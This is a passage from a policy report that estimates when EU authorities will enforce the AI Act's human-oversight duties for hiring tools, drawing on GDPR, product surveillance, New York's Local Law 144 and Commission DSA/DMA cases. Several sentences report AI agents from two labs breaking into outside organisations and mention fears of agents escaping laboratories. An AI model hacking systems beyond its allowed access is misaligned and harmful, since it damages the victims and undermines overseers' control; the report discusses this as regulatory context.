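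The lack of a lead authority and the fact that most deployers are local suggest that cases will move faster than under the GDPR. A retailer in Lyon or a hospital in Porto will answer to an authority in its own country, without waiting for the Irish regulator. For them, the Berlin authority's €300,000 fine on a bank is a better comparison than the dispute over Meta's contract. Zhou warns that without a one-stop-shop, companies may have to deal with several authorities at once, but this will affect providers that sell across Europe more than a typical employer. Cases against mid-sized employers may be less likely to start, however, because organised complainants started many of the main GDPR cases, and these employers attract less attention from journalists and campaigners than Meta does.

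Not having to handle individual complaints should help an active authority. Zhou notes that regulators under the GDPR also have to deal with minor matters, such as a bank that failed to erase a customer's incorrect phone number. AI Act authorities can concentrate on high-risk systems and choose their own targets. Data protection authorities had the power to do this too, but complaints took up much of their time. A telecoms regulator with several other laws to enforce may not have the time either. And if an authority does nothing, a rejected applicant has fewer legal means of forcing it to act. The change therefore widens the gap between active and passive authorities.

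Zhou also expects authorities to spend time deciding which systems are high-risk, and gives the example of an AI medical device still in clinical trials. This should be less of a problem for hiring systems, because Annex III lists them explicitly.

Independence matters most when the deployer is a public body. Data protection authorities are independent of government, whereas Spain's AI authority comes under the country's digital transformation department, according to Zhou. That should make little difference to a case against a supermarket, but a case against a welfare agency could be more awkward because one part of the government would be investigating another. The Act requires authorities to be more independent when they supervise AI in policing, migration and justice, but not in welfare or public-sector hiring.

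The power to withdraw a product is the AI Act's clearest improvement on the GDPR. A GDPR authority can stop one organisation from using data unlawfully, but a market surveillance authority can make the provider correct its tool for every employer that uses it. Such an order could also change a company's conduct while it contests a fine, as happened with Amazon in Luxembourg. Authorities may hesitate to ban a tool that thousands of employers rely on, so they will probably use the power mostly as a threat. The power is also of little use when the tool is well designed but the employer gives its recruiters only ten seconds to review each applicant.

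On balance, the GDPR comparison supports a forecast of uneven enforcement much better than one of slow enforcement. It offers little evidence about the quality of routine checks, for which two other laws provide better evidence.

### How the EU checks products

Product law is part of how the AI Act is enforced, because Article 74 applies the EU's general market surveillance law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), to AI systems. That Regulation has applied since July 2021 to goods ranging from toys to pressure equipment. The EU has about 1,000 market surveillance authorities, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the implementation of Article 4* (2025).

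These authorities carry out far more checks than data protection authorities do. The Commission's report covers one rule, Article 4 of the Regulation, which requires certain products to have a responsible business in the EU that inspectors can contact. Authorities that answered a survey reported 29,745 checks of this rule in 2022. The comparison with GDPR investigations is loose, since a check may involve little more than reading a label. Still, the number suggests that product inspectors act without waiting for a complaint.

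The number of breaches authorities find depends heavily on where they look. On average, they found non-compliant products in about 10% of their general checks. In the checks of Article 4, the product named no responsible business in 7% of cases, and the details were wrong in another 5%. In a joint operation in 2023, by contrast, authorities from 11 countries examined 215 online offers from sellers outside the EU and asked who the responsible business was. They got a name in 43% of cases, but only 34% of their requests to the named businesses produced a confirmation. Of the 215 offers, 31 (14%) complied.

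Foreign online sellers are probably among the worst offenders, so the 14% doesn't describe the whole market. The second round of questions is more relevant to AI. If the inspectors had accepted the first answers, they would have overestimated compliance threefold. An inspector enforcing the AI Act could make the same mistake by accepting an employer's written oversight procedure without testing it.

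Authorities mostly added the new duty to inspections they were already doing, and very rarely got extra money for it. Of the 108 that answered the relevant questions, 92 had checked compliance with Article 4, but only 18 of those had carried out checks that focused on it. Half of the authorities saw no change in overall compliance or safety, and another 37% had no opinion. The Commission found no clear sign that the rule had improved compliance, although it had little more than two years of data. The survey replies were also unevenly spread, with 25 from Germany and one each from France and Poland.

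Official evaluations have long criticised product surveillance, and a new regulation evidently did not settle the concerns. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* found the previous law "not fully effective" and its cost-effectiveness limited. The Product Compliance Institute's *Revision of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* (2025) gives a preliminary list of possible problems with the current law, including too little pooled expertise and inconsistent national enforcement, often linked to a lack of staff and money.

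More recent figures are mixed. Pandiello (2026) reports in *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows* that the share of imports officials check has fallen to its lowest level since 2022, with wide differences between national authorities. In one EU-wide operation, more than half of the toys and small electronics checked broke the rules. But the EU's alert system for dangerous products recorded 4,671 alerts and 5,794 follow-up actions in 2025, double the 2022 figures, according to Mazzantini (2026) in *EU report on product safety in the single market*. Authorities therefore do act on alerts, but unevenly. Stieffatre, in *2025 a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU*, singles out Italy, where only 19 of 1,193 alerts led to action by consumer protection authorities.

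Repeated checks may improve compliance quickly when the duty is simple and falls on a few large companies. In a 2026 check of 35 online marketplaces, 91% had registered with the EU's safety portal and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). But 42% of the nearly 1,700 individual listings checked lacked required details. Makers of hiring software may likewise complete their paperwork well before thousands of employers change how their recruiters work.

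The main reason for caution is that AI systems are unusual products. Chemical risks were the main threat in over half of the 2025 alerts, and a laboratory can measure the chemicals in a face cream. Inspectors have no comparable test of whether a hiring tool allows effective oversight, although the European standard on human oversight may eventually provide one. Product law also deals mainly with those who make and sell goods, so its record is weak evidence of how authorities will supervise employers that use AI systems.

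EU institutions are considering changes to the market surveillance rules. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, recommends in its opinion *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* that future revisions address the specific characteristics of AI. Euronews reports in *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) that a draft law would introduce a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. The Commission must complete a full evaluation of the current Regulation by the end of 2026.

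### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest comparison in subject matter. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study, describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

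Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A single breach lasting a year could therefore cost almost $550,000, enough to matter to most employers if they expect the city to impose it.

Employers can avoid the law in much the same way that organisations can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that its recruiters make the real decision and that the law doesn't apply. The AI Act largely prevents this, because a tool that scores job applicants is high-risk however much weight the employer gives the score.

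Few employers seem to have complied. Consumer Reports' *New Research* found 14 published audits and 12 notices in a sample of 267 employers. An outsider can't tell how many of the others broke the law and how many had no covered tool. The researchers suspected that employers published favourable audits and withheld bad ones, since a bad audit could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. By September 2024, the city had taken no enforcement action, but some employers had stopped using the tools anyway, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

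New York City received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many breaches there were. When staff of the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, made 12 test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

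The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also tested the quality of the city's checks. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving, for example, the auditor's independence and the data used. These 17 are not proven breaches, so the figures don't give a true detection rate. The sample also left out employers that had published nothing, and the worst breaches may be among them.

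Still, the difference is large, and a lack of outside expertise doesn't explain it. The department had its own enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that the department used neither when deciding whether violations had occurred. European plans to pool AI experts in a central office, such as Ireland's, will help only if inspectors consult those experts.

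The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had made it rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified.

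New York may now become stricter. Under a new mayor and commissioner, the department has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. Law firms have some interest in making enforcement sound imminent, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee cases about hiring tools. But the change shows that an authority close to elected politicians can change course within a year. Enforcement in Europe could also become stricter or weaker in this way.

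### The best record for each duty

Product surveillance is the best guide to how authorities will enforce the provider's duty to design a tool that people can oversee. Based on that record, they will probably check many documents, run occasional joint operations and ask for corrections more often than they impose fines, with large differences between countries. Inspectors should be good at spotting a missing override button or incomplete instructions, but without a finished standard they will be much worse at judging whether the design makes recruiters too ready to agree with the tool. The GDPR record becomes more relevant if a very large provider fights a fine in court.

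No past enforcement record closely matches the employer's oversight duties. The GDPR cases on automated decisions come closest, because authorities and courts at least had to consider whether a human was meaningfully involved. These cases suggest that the first successful ones under the AI Act will concern employers with no overseer or only untrained ones, and that a union or campaign group will often be behind them. Careless review by a trained recruiter will probably go unpunished for longer. New York's experience suggests that an authority that waits for complaints may have hardly any cases.

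New York's experience is the best guide to whether employers will tell applicants about the tool. Early compliance could be poor, even though a notice costs almost nothing, because applicants who don't get one have little reason to complain. The AI Act's wider scope should make missing notices easier to prove, and the GDPR's transparency cases show that authorities can win on documents alone. But an authority has to know which employers use such tools before it can find the breaches. It could start by asking the providers for their customer lists.

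## What enforcement should be expected, and when?

Nobody can enforce the AI Act's oversight rules for hiring tools yet, but authorities have begun to enforce other parts of the law. The prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and the penalty rules since August 2025. Authorities could make little use of those penalties for the first year, because the chapter on market surveillance, which contains most of the powers to investigate, did not apply until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives that date as the start of enforcement for the prohibitions and the Article 50 transparency duties.

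### Enforcement so far

Denmark has taken the clearest national action on the prohibitions. Its digital agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections, which covered telemarketing and other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No fine under the Act had attracted wide notice by early December, but a small national penalty could easily have gone unreported because authorities do not have to publish their decisions.

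The Article 50 duties are only four months old. The grace period for marking the output of older generative systems ended only on 2 December 2026, the day a ban on non-consensual AI-made intimate images took effect (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). It would be surprising if an authority had already completed a contested case about any of these rules.

The Commission has moved faster, but on general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It had also asked some developers of the most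 advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests, and its date may be why the requests are sometimes placed in that month.

Two of the companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked into outside organisations during the summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already handed over files voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts some research and testing.

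None of the requests concerns human oversight of high-risk systems. If a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering. A fine for breaking the rules themselves requires formal proceedings, which include preliminary findings and the company's written reply. The procedure for these proceedings has been in force only since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

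On copyright, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. Officials can establish either failing without visiting the developer. Data protection authorities enforcing the GDPR's rules on automated decisions also began with cases where documents were missing or no human was involved, and national AI authorities will probably do the same.

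### Adding GDPR durations to December 2027

We can roughly estimate when the oversight rules might be enforced by starting from 2 December 2027, when the rules for hiring, credit and the other Annex III uses begin, and adding the time that GDPR cases took.

| GDPR case | Time taken | Equivalent date under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Google in France, complaint to fine | 8 months | August 2028 |
| Food delivery companies in Italy, inspection to fine | about 2 years | late 2029 |
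| Meta's contract with its users, complaint to decision | 4 years 7 months | July 2032 |
| Uber in the Netherlands, complaint to fine | about 6 years | late 2033 |

A case against a single employer should resemble the French and Italian cases more than the Meta case, because the employer's national authority can decide it alone and the facts can be just as simple. For example, an inspector enforcing the AI Act could check whether an application form mentions the hiring tool.

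But August 2028 is close to the earliest date to expect enforcement. The eight months in France began on the GDPR's first working day because a campaign group had a complaint ready. The French authority also had decades of experience with data protection, whereas many AI authorities will be handling their first cases under a new law. The table also assumes a complaint or inspection on 2 December 2027, but the drivers' complaint against Uber came about two years after the GDPR took effect.

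Counting from the day the GDPR applied, 25 May 2018, avoids that assumption and gives much later dates. The Italian fines, imposed partly for the lack of any procedure for human intervention, came just over three years later, which corresponds to early 2031 under the AI Act. The Dutch fine on Uber for suspending drivers without human involvement came after eight years and three months, which corresponds to early 2036.

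These later dates are probably too pessimistic. Data protection authorities had the whole GDPR to enforce and could reasonably leave automated decisions until later. Human oversight, however, is among the main requirements for high-risk AI. The AI Act also states the employer's duty directly, so an authority does not first have to decide whether a decision was "solely" automated.

### How far the grace period and late authorities push the dates back

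In the first years, inspectors will often find tools that the Act does not yet cover, because systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. If employers replaced, or providers redesigned, a fifth of hiring tools each year, the Act would cover 20% of the tools in use after one year, 36% after two and 49% after three. The one-fifth rate is an assumption, and the true rate depends largely on whether regulators count retraining a model as a significant change.

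Because of the exemption, the authority in every early case must also find out when the provider sold the first copy of the tool, and what has changed since then, before it can ask whether a recruiter was trained. The employer may not know, and the provider may be in another country.

Authorities that start late will add to the delay. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, notes that several countries still had no authority on the Commission's 7 September 2026 list of national contacts, and that others had named one that was awaiting final approval.

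In a more realistic timetable for an ordinary case against an employer, an authority may take 6 to 12 months to learn of a possible breach involving a tool that the Act covers. Inexperience could add 3 to 6 months, and the investigation itself might take 8 to 24. The total is 17 to 42 months, which puts the first decisions between May 2029 and June 2031. A case about a missing notice would be decided near the start of that period, and a dispute over whether recruiters really exercised their judgement near the end or later.

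### Six estimates

The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, given as ranges because the evidence does not justify a single figure. The estimates about penalties allow for the chance that the EU postpones the rules again. A penalty counts from the day it becomes public, even if the company appeals. It may be a fine, a formal warning or another measure that the law treats as a penalty, but not a request or order to correct a system.

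| Event | Date | Probability | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another postponement of the Annex III rules | before 2 December 2027 | 15–30% | An EU law in force that moves the start date for all or most Annex III systems |
| First penalty for not informing affected people | by 31 December 2029 | 35–55% | A penalty on a deployer for failing to give workers or applicants the notice that Article 26 requires |
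| First penalty for having no competent overseer | by 31 December 2030 | 35–55% | A penalty on a deployer that assigned nobody, or somebody without the training or authority for the task |
| First penalty for oversight that failed in practice | by 31 December 2031 | 15–30% | A penalty where a trained overseer was in place and the authority relied on evidence of how that person worked |
| First penalty on a public body | by 31 December 2031 | 40–60% | A penalty for breaching the deployer's duties in Article 26 or the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights in Article 27 |
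| First fine by the AI Office under Article 75 | by 31 December 2029 | 15–30% | A fine on the provider of an AI system for any breach of the Act; fines that concern only a general-purpose model do not count |

Missing notices are the most likely subject of an early penalty, because only one authority in the EU has to impose one. If ten reasonably active authorities each have a 4% chance of imposing such a penalty by the end of 2029, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. With an 8% chance each, it is about 57%. These estimates are somewhat too high because they assume the authorities are independent, whereas a postponement or a court ruling would affect all ten at once.

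Although the breach is simple, the estimated chance is only 4% to 8% per authority because applicants rarely know they should have received a notice and product inspectors usually ask for a correction before they penalise anyone. New York also took no enforcement action in the first 14 months of its hiring law. If corrective orders counted, the estimate would be perhaps 15 percentage points higher.

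**The absence of a competent overseer** is harder to establish than a missing notice. The inspector has to request staff records, interview people, and decide how much training and authority is enough. An employer that assigned nobody would be an easy case, but most large employers will have named someone on paper by then. The forecast date is therefore a year later than for missing notices, with the same probability.

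**Oversight that failed in practice** has the weakest precedent. If an event has not occurred in T years and nothing else is known about its frequency, a version of Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it occurs in the next t years at t ÷ (T + t). The GDPR has applied for about 8.5 years without a prominent fine of this kind, and the AI Act's rules will have applied for 4.1 years by the end of 2031. The estimated chance of such a fine under the AI Act by then is therefore 4.1 ÷ 12.6, or about 33%.

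The AI Act's explicit duty is a reason to go above that figure. The grace period, the authorities' inexperience, the unfinished standard on human oversight and the lack of any pass mark for reviewers are reasons to go below it. These seem to weigh more, so the estimate is 15–30%. An authority that used planted errors or blind second reviews could produce the first such case earlier, but it would need an employer's cooperation or a clear legal basis in national law.

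Regulators are generally willing to act against **public bodies**. Three of the four GDPR fines that Ireland imposed in 2025 fell on them. A missing impact assessment would also be easy to prove. However, public bodies have until August 2030 to make older systems comply, some governments may exempt them from fines, and the authority may answer to the same government as the agency it investigates. Most of the probability of enforcement against them therefore falls in 2030 and 2031.

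The AI Office is more likely to fine a provider over a chatbot, unmarked synthetic content or banned images than over a hiring tool. The rules on the first three already apply and affect far more people. The chance of an AI Office fine for breaching Article 14 by the end of 2029 is probably below 5%. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports in its headline that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and many of them will likely be busy with the agents that broke into other organisations.

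The risk to employers could remain low even after a first penalty. About 1% of GDPR cases ended in a fine, and nothing so far suggests a higher rate for the AI Act. If the first notice case arrives in 2029, there could still be fewer than ten published penalties for breaches of the oversight duties a year later.

Existing predictions are harder to test because they do not set dates. Zhou, in a comparison of the two laws, and the European Parliament's research service, in a briefing, both expect uneven enforcement. 高 expects enforcement of the high-risk rules to remain limited largely by how quickly national regulators are ready to work. All three predictions fit the estimates here, but they would also fit a first penalty in 2028 or in 2035.

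### Why there could be more enforcement

The best reason to expect more enforcement is that campaigners and unions have had years to prepare. A group could file complaints against large employers on the day the rules start to apply, 2 December 2027, just as noyb filed complaints on the GDPR's first day. This time the group would not need to represent anyone affected. It could check hundreds of application forms, compare them with software companies' published customer lists, and send each authority a complete file. Such a complaint would remove most of the 6 to 12 months in the timetable above.

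Political pressure has also grown since the summer of 2026. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had hacked the platform Hugging Face, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the Office had "started enforcing these rules". Brinsa notes that the 17 September agenda of the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, included enforcement priorities and cooperation on market surveillance.

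This pressure could increase enforcement against hiring tools in two ways. Governments that fear losing control of AI may give their authorities more money, some of which would pay for inspectors who understand ordinary systems. The phrase "human oversight" has also become politically important, so an authority that fined an employer for sham oversight would certainly attract public attention. A determined authority, such as Spain's dedicated agency, could do this without anyone else's permission.

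The weakness of this argument is that the incidents concern frontier models. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites experts who doubt that the Commission's powers extend far enough even for those models. A government worried about agents escaping from laboratories may well move specialists off CV tools, at least for the next two years. The estimates therefore give the pressure only a little weight.

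### Why there could be less, or none by 2029

The rules may be delayed again. Under the original schedule described by the Council of the EU, the whole Act would have applied by 2 August 2027, four months before the hiring rules are now due to start. Late standards and late national authorities led to the first delay, and both problems remain. If the standard on human oversight is not ready by the summer of 2027, companies will be able to repeat the arguments that succeeded the first time.

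A second general delay is much less likely than not, because lawmakers set the AI Act's new dates in July 2026 and would have to change them within about 16 months, after a year in which AI systems broke into several companies. It would have a precedent, though, since the EU postponed its deforestation regulation in December 2024 and again a year later.

The first postponement took about eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, and the Council gave final approval only about five weeks before the old deadline, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). At the same speed, a second postponement would need a proposal by about the beginning of April 2027. If there is none by then, the risk of another delay would shrink but not disappear, because a short law that changed only the dates could pass more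 quickly.

Another year's delay would probably set enforcement back by more than a year. If the cut-off for exempt systems also moved, as it did in 2026, providers would have until the end of 2028 to put their tools on the market under the old rules, and authorities would find even fewer covered systems in their first inspections.

Even without a delay, the public might see almost no enforcement. An authority might write to an employer, receive a revised notice and a training certificate, and close the file without a penalty. Product inspectors often work this way. All the estimates about penalties could then prove too high even though some employers had improved. A count of penalties is therefore a poor measure of compliance, but this report uses it because it is one of the few results that outsiders can check.

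Companies may also contest the law's scope before they contest the facts. OpenAI and Anthropic can invoke the research exemption, and the provider of a hiring tool can invoke the grace period. An authority that expects such a dispute may prefer to wait for another country's courts to settle the question. If most authorities wait, the first case will come late even though any of them could have started it sooner.

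### Signs that should change the estimates

Several events before the end of 2028 will show whether the timetable is too slow or too fast.

| When | What to look for | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2027 | A Commission proposal to move the Annex III date | Postponement rises to 60–80% if there is one, and falls to 5–15% if there is not |
| During 2027 | The final standard on human oversight | With a clear test and a target result, oversight that failed in practice rises by 5 to 10 percentage points |
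| 2 August 2027 | Reports by governments on the staff and budgets of their AI authorities | If most have only a few specialists, both penalties on overseers fall by about 10 points |
| By 2 December 2027 | A first national penalty under Article 50 | Missing notices rise by 10 to 15 points if there is one, and fall by about 10 if there is not |
| December 2027 to March 2028 | Complaints by unions or campaign groups against named employers | Missing notices rise by 10 to 15 points |
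| During 2028 | Requests by authorities for providers' customer lists, or inspections of employers that nobody has complained about | Missing notices and absent overseers each rise by about 10 points |

The Article 50 sign deserves the most attention. By December 2027 national authorities will have had 16 months to enforce the duty to tell people about chatbots and deep fakes. Compliance with that duty is about as easy to check as compliance with the employer's duty to tell applicants about a hiring tool. An authority that has penalised nobody for a missing chatbot notice is therefore unlikely to start by penalising employers. A lack of penalties would be weaker evidence of this if authorities had published corrective orders instead, since the orders would at least show that inspectors were checking compliance.

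Providers' behaviour in the autumn of 2027 could matter as much as anything the authorities do. If many of them launch products just before the deadline and then advertise that the design has not changed, most employers will remain outside the rules for longer, and penalties on employers should be expected a year or more later. A court ruling or Commission guidance that treated retraining a scoring model as a significant change would have the opposite effect, because few hiring tools go several years without retraining.

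## Would enforcement by the European Commission work better?

A passive national authority can leave a breach unpunished for years, so one remedy is to make a single European body responsible for enforcement. The EU has done this in part by giving the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for some systems, such as those that model developers build on their own models. None of the Office's known cases concerns human oversight, but the Commission has been enforcing two other digital laws against large companies since late 2023, and its record there gives some idea of what to expect.

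### How the AI Office would handle a case

If the Portuguese authority from the earlier example asks the AI Office to examine the design of a model developer's hiring tool, the Office must say within four months whether it will act. The rest of the procedure is in Articles 75a to 75d, which the European Parliament and Council added to the AI Act in July 2026.

The Office can ask the developer for information by simple request or by formal decision. The developer may ignore a simple request, but it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover for a false or misleading reply. It must answer a formal decision or challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice. The Office can also demand access to the tool and an explanation of how it works.

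The Commission can order the developer to keep any data that might serve as evidence, but the order would not bind the Portuguese employer, which remains under national supervision.

Officials can inspect the developer remotely or on site. They can enter its offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a national judge's permission and police help if necessary. But they can enter only premises in the EU, and many of the largest model developers do most of their engineering in the United States, so remote access and written questions will probably produce more evidence than visits.

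If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Office can make the developer's commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks those commitments or gave misleading information, or if the facts change materially. If the case isn't closed this way, the Office sends the developer its preliminary findings, considers the reply, and decides whether there was a breach. If it finds one, it can order changes and impose a fine.

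A developer that ignores the order faces a further penalty for each day of delay. The limit is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which most plausibly means 5% of an average day's turnover. For a company that turns over €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day.

Unlike national authorities, the Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. The Commission already publishes decisions under other laws in some detail. For example, its decision on Google Search, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), is public except for the confidential parts, with a summary in every official EU language. A national authority with a similar case could use the same reasoning. However, the rule does not cover a refusal to open a case, so the public might never learn that the Portuguese authority had asked for one.

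The Office's only deadline in this process is four months for its first reply. It can investigate for as long as it likes, but its power to fine expires five years after the breach ends.

| | GDPR one-stop-shop | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigates and decides | Lead authority | AI Office |
| Role of other authorities | Can object; the European Data Protection Board settles disputes | Can request a case and may be consulted, but cannot block a decision |
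| Deadline for the investigation | None; 15 months to a draft decision for cases begun after 2 April 2027 | None |
| Highest fine | 4% of turnover or €20 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Appeals | National courts, and EU courts against the Board's decisions | EU courts |
| Publication | Varies between authorities | Required |

Central enforcement removes the stage in which authorities argue with each other. In the dispute about Meta's contract with its users, that stage took about a quarter of the total time, so a central enforcer would also have to investigate faster to save much time.

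Enforcement by the Commission would also remove a safeguard. If the AI Office took as lenient a view of human oversight as Ireland's regulator took of Meta's contract, the national authorities could not have it overruled.

### The Commission's record since 2023

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. National authorities supervise most platforms, but the Commission supervises those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The Commission can ask for information, open an investigation, issue preliminary findings and then impose a fine of up to 6% of turnover, unless the company first agrees to binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The AI Office's procedure is very similar. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies, known as gatekeepers, may treat their competitors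 and business customers.

The table shows how long prominent cases took, counted from the day the Commission announced that it was opening them.

| Case | Law | Opened | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, rewards for watching videos | DSA | April 2024 | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| Apple, app store rules | DMA | March 2024 | €500 million, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Meta, "consent or pay" | DMA | March 2024 | €200 million, April 2025 | 13 months |
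| Temu, illegal products | DSA | October 2024 | €200 million, 2026 | under 21 months |
| X, transparency | DSA | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | DSA | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Google, search and app store | DMA | March 2024 | €890 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, scam advertisements | DSA | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months, still open |

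The AliExpress fine is the largest so far under the DSA, according to Corder (2026), in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. Google's fine, made up of two penalties, is the largest for a single company under the DMA, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). The Commission also gave Google 60 days to end both practices.

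The Commission's fines in the table took between 13 and 28 months, much less than the 33 to 79 months the Irish regulator took to reach its GDPR decisions on WhatsApp, Meta and Google. But the French regulator was faster than the Commission in one case, fining Google after eight months.

The comparison makes the Commission look a little faster than it is. Its durations start when it formally opens a case, often after months of questioning the company, whereas some of the GDPR durations start with a complaint. The table also leaves out most of the cases that are still open. The Commission has also missed the DMA's target, which is to try to decide within 12 months. It came close in the Apple and Meta cases, but Google's case took more than twice as long.

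The Commission has been unusually busy in the last few weeks. On 17 November 2026, it issued new preliminary findings against Temu, according to Euronews' *EU warns Temu over failing to stop sale of illegal and unsafe* (2026). The European Commission (2026) also listed a preliminary finding against TikTok among that month's news. By the end of November, it had accepted commitments from Meta on reporting illegal content (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). It issued the findings on scam advertisements on 3 December.

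Commitments can be quick, as with TikTok, but Meta's took about two and a half years. Meta agreed to provide easily accessible ways to report content and complain about moderation, which were already "required by the Digital Services Act", according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A hiring software provider could similarly settle by adding an override button in 2030 that it should have had in 2027. Users would still benefit, and unlike many amicable settlements under the GDPR, the deal would be public and binding.

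### Does the Commission judge quality as well as paperwork?

The Commission, like the data protection authorities, began with breaches that are easy to prove. Its first DSA fine, on X, was for a misleading "verified" badge, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. Officials could check all three from their desks.

The cases against Temu go further. The €200 million fine seems to have mainly concerned how the company assessed its risks. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu then agreed to an action plan, under which it would assess its risks properly and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* addressed the harder question of whether those measures were "reasonable,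 proportionate and effective". The Commission took two years to reach even this preliminary answer.

The latest Meta case comes closest to human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies that include "adequate training and resources to human reviewers" who look for scam advertisements. The AI Act requires employers to give very similar support to recruiters who oversee a hiring tool. But Meta can still reply, and the Commission appears to have relied largely on the scams that got through to infer that reviewers needed more support. Hiring offers less evidence of this kind, because wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant, unlike running a scam advertisement, usually leaves no identifiable victim or public trace.

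If the Portuguese authority sent its request in January 2028, the Office would have to reply by May. If the Office opened a case at once and took as long as the Commission did to impose its DSA and DMA fines, it would decide between roughly June 2029 and September 2030. A dispute about whether the design encourages recruiters to accept every ranking could well take longer.

### Appeals

Companies contest central enforcement too. Zalando and Amazon both challenged the Commission's decision to treat them as very large platforms, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed. The adult site Stripchat pursued its challenge even after the Commission dropped its designation, according to Peers, and lost in October 2026. So far, these disputes have mostly been about whether the strictest rules apply to a company. Providers of AI systems will have similar reasons to argue about whether the AI Office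 or a national authority supervises their tool, or whether it is exempt because it was already on the market.

A challenge to a large fine can take much longer than the investigation. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 in a competition case about Android phones. The General Court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that amount on 2 July 2026, nearly eight years after the Commission's decision. The Commission has also lost in court. In 2024 the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over advertising contracts.

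Still, appealing a Commission fine gives a company less financial relief than appealing a GDPR fine in Ireland, which is not payable until a court confirms it. A company that challenges a Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The same rules should apply to the AI Office's fines. Developers would have less reason to appeal just to delay payment, though they might still appeal in the hope of winning.

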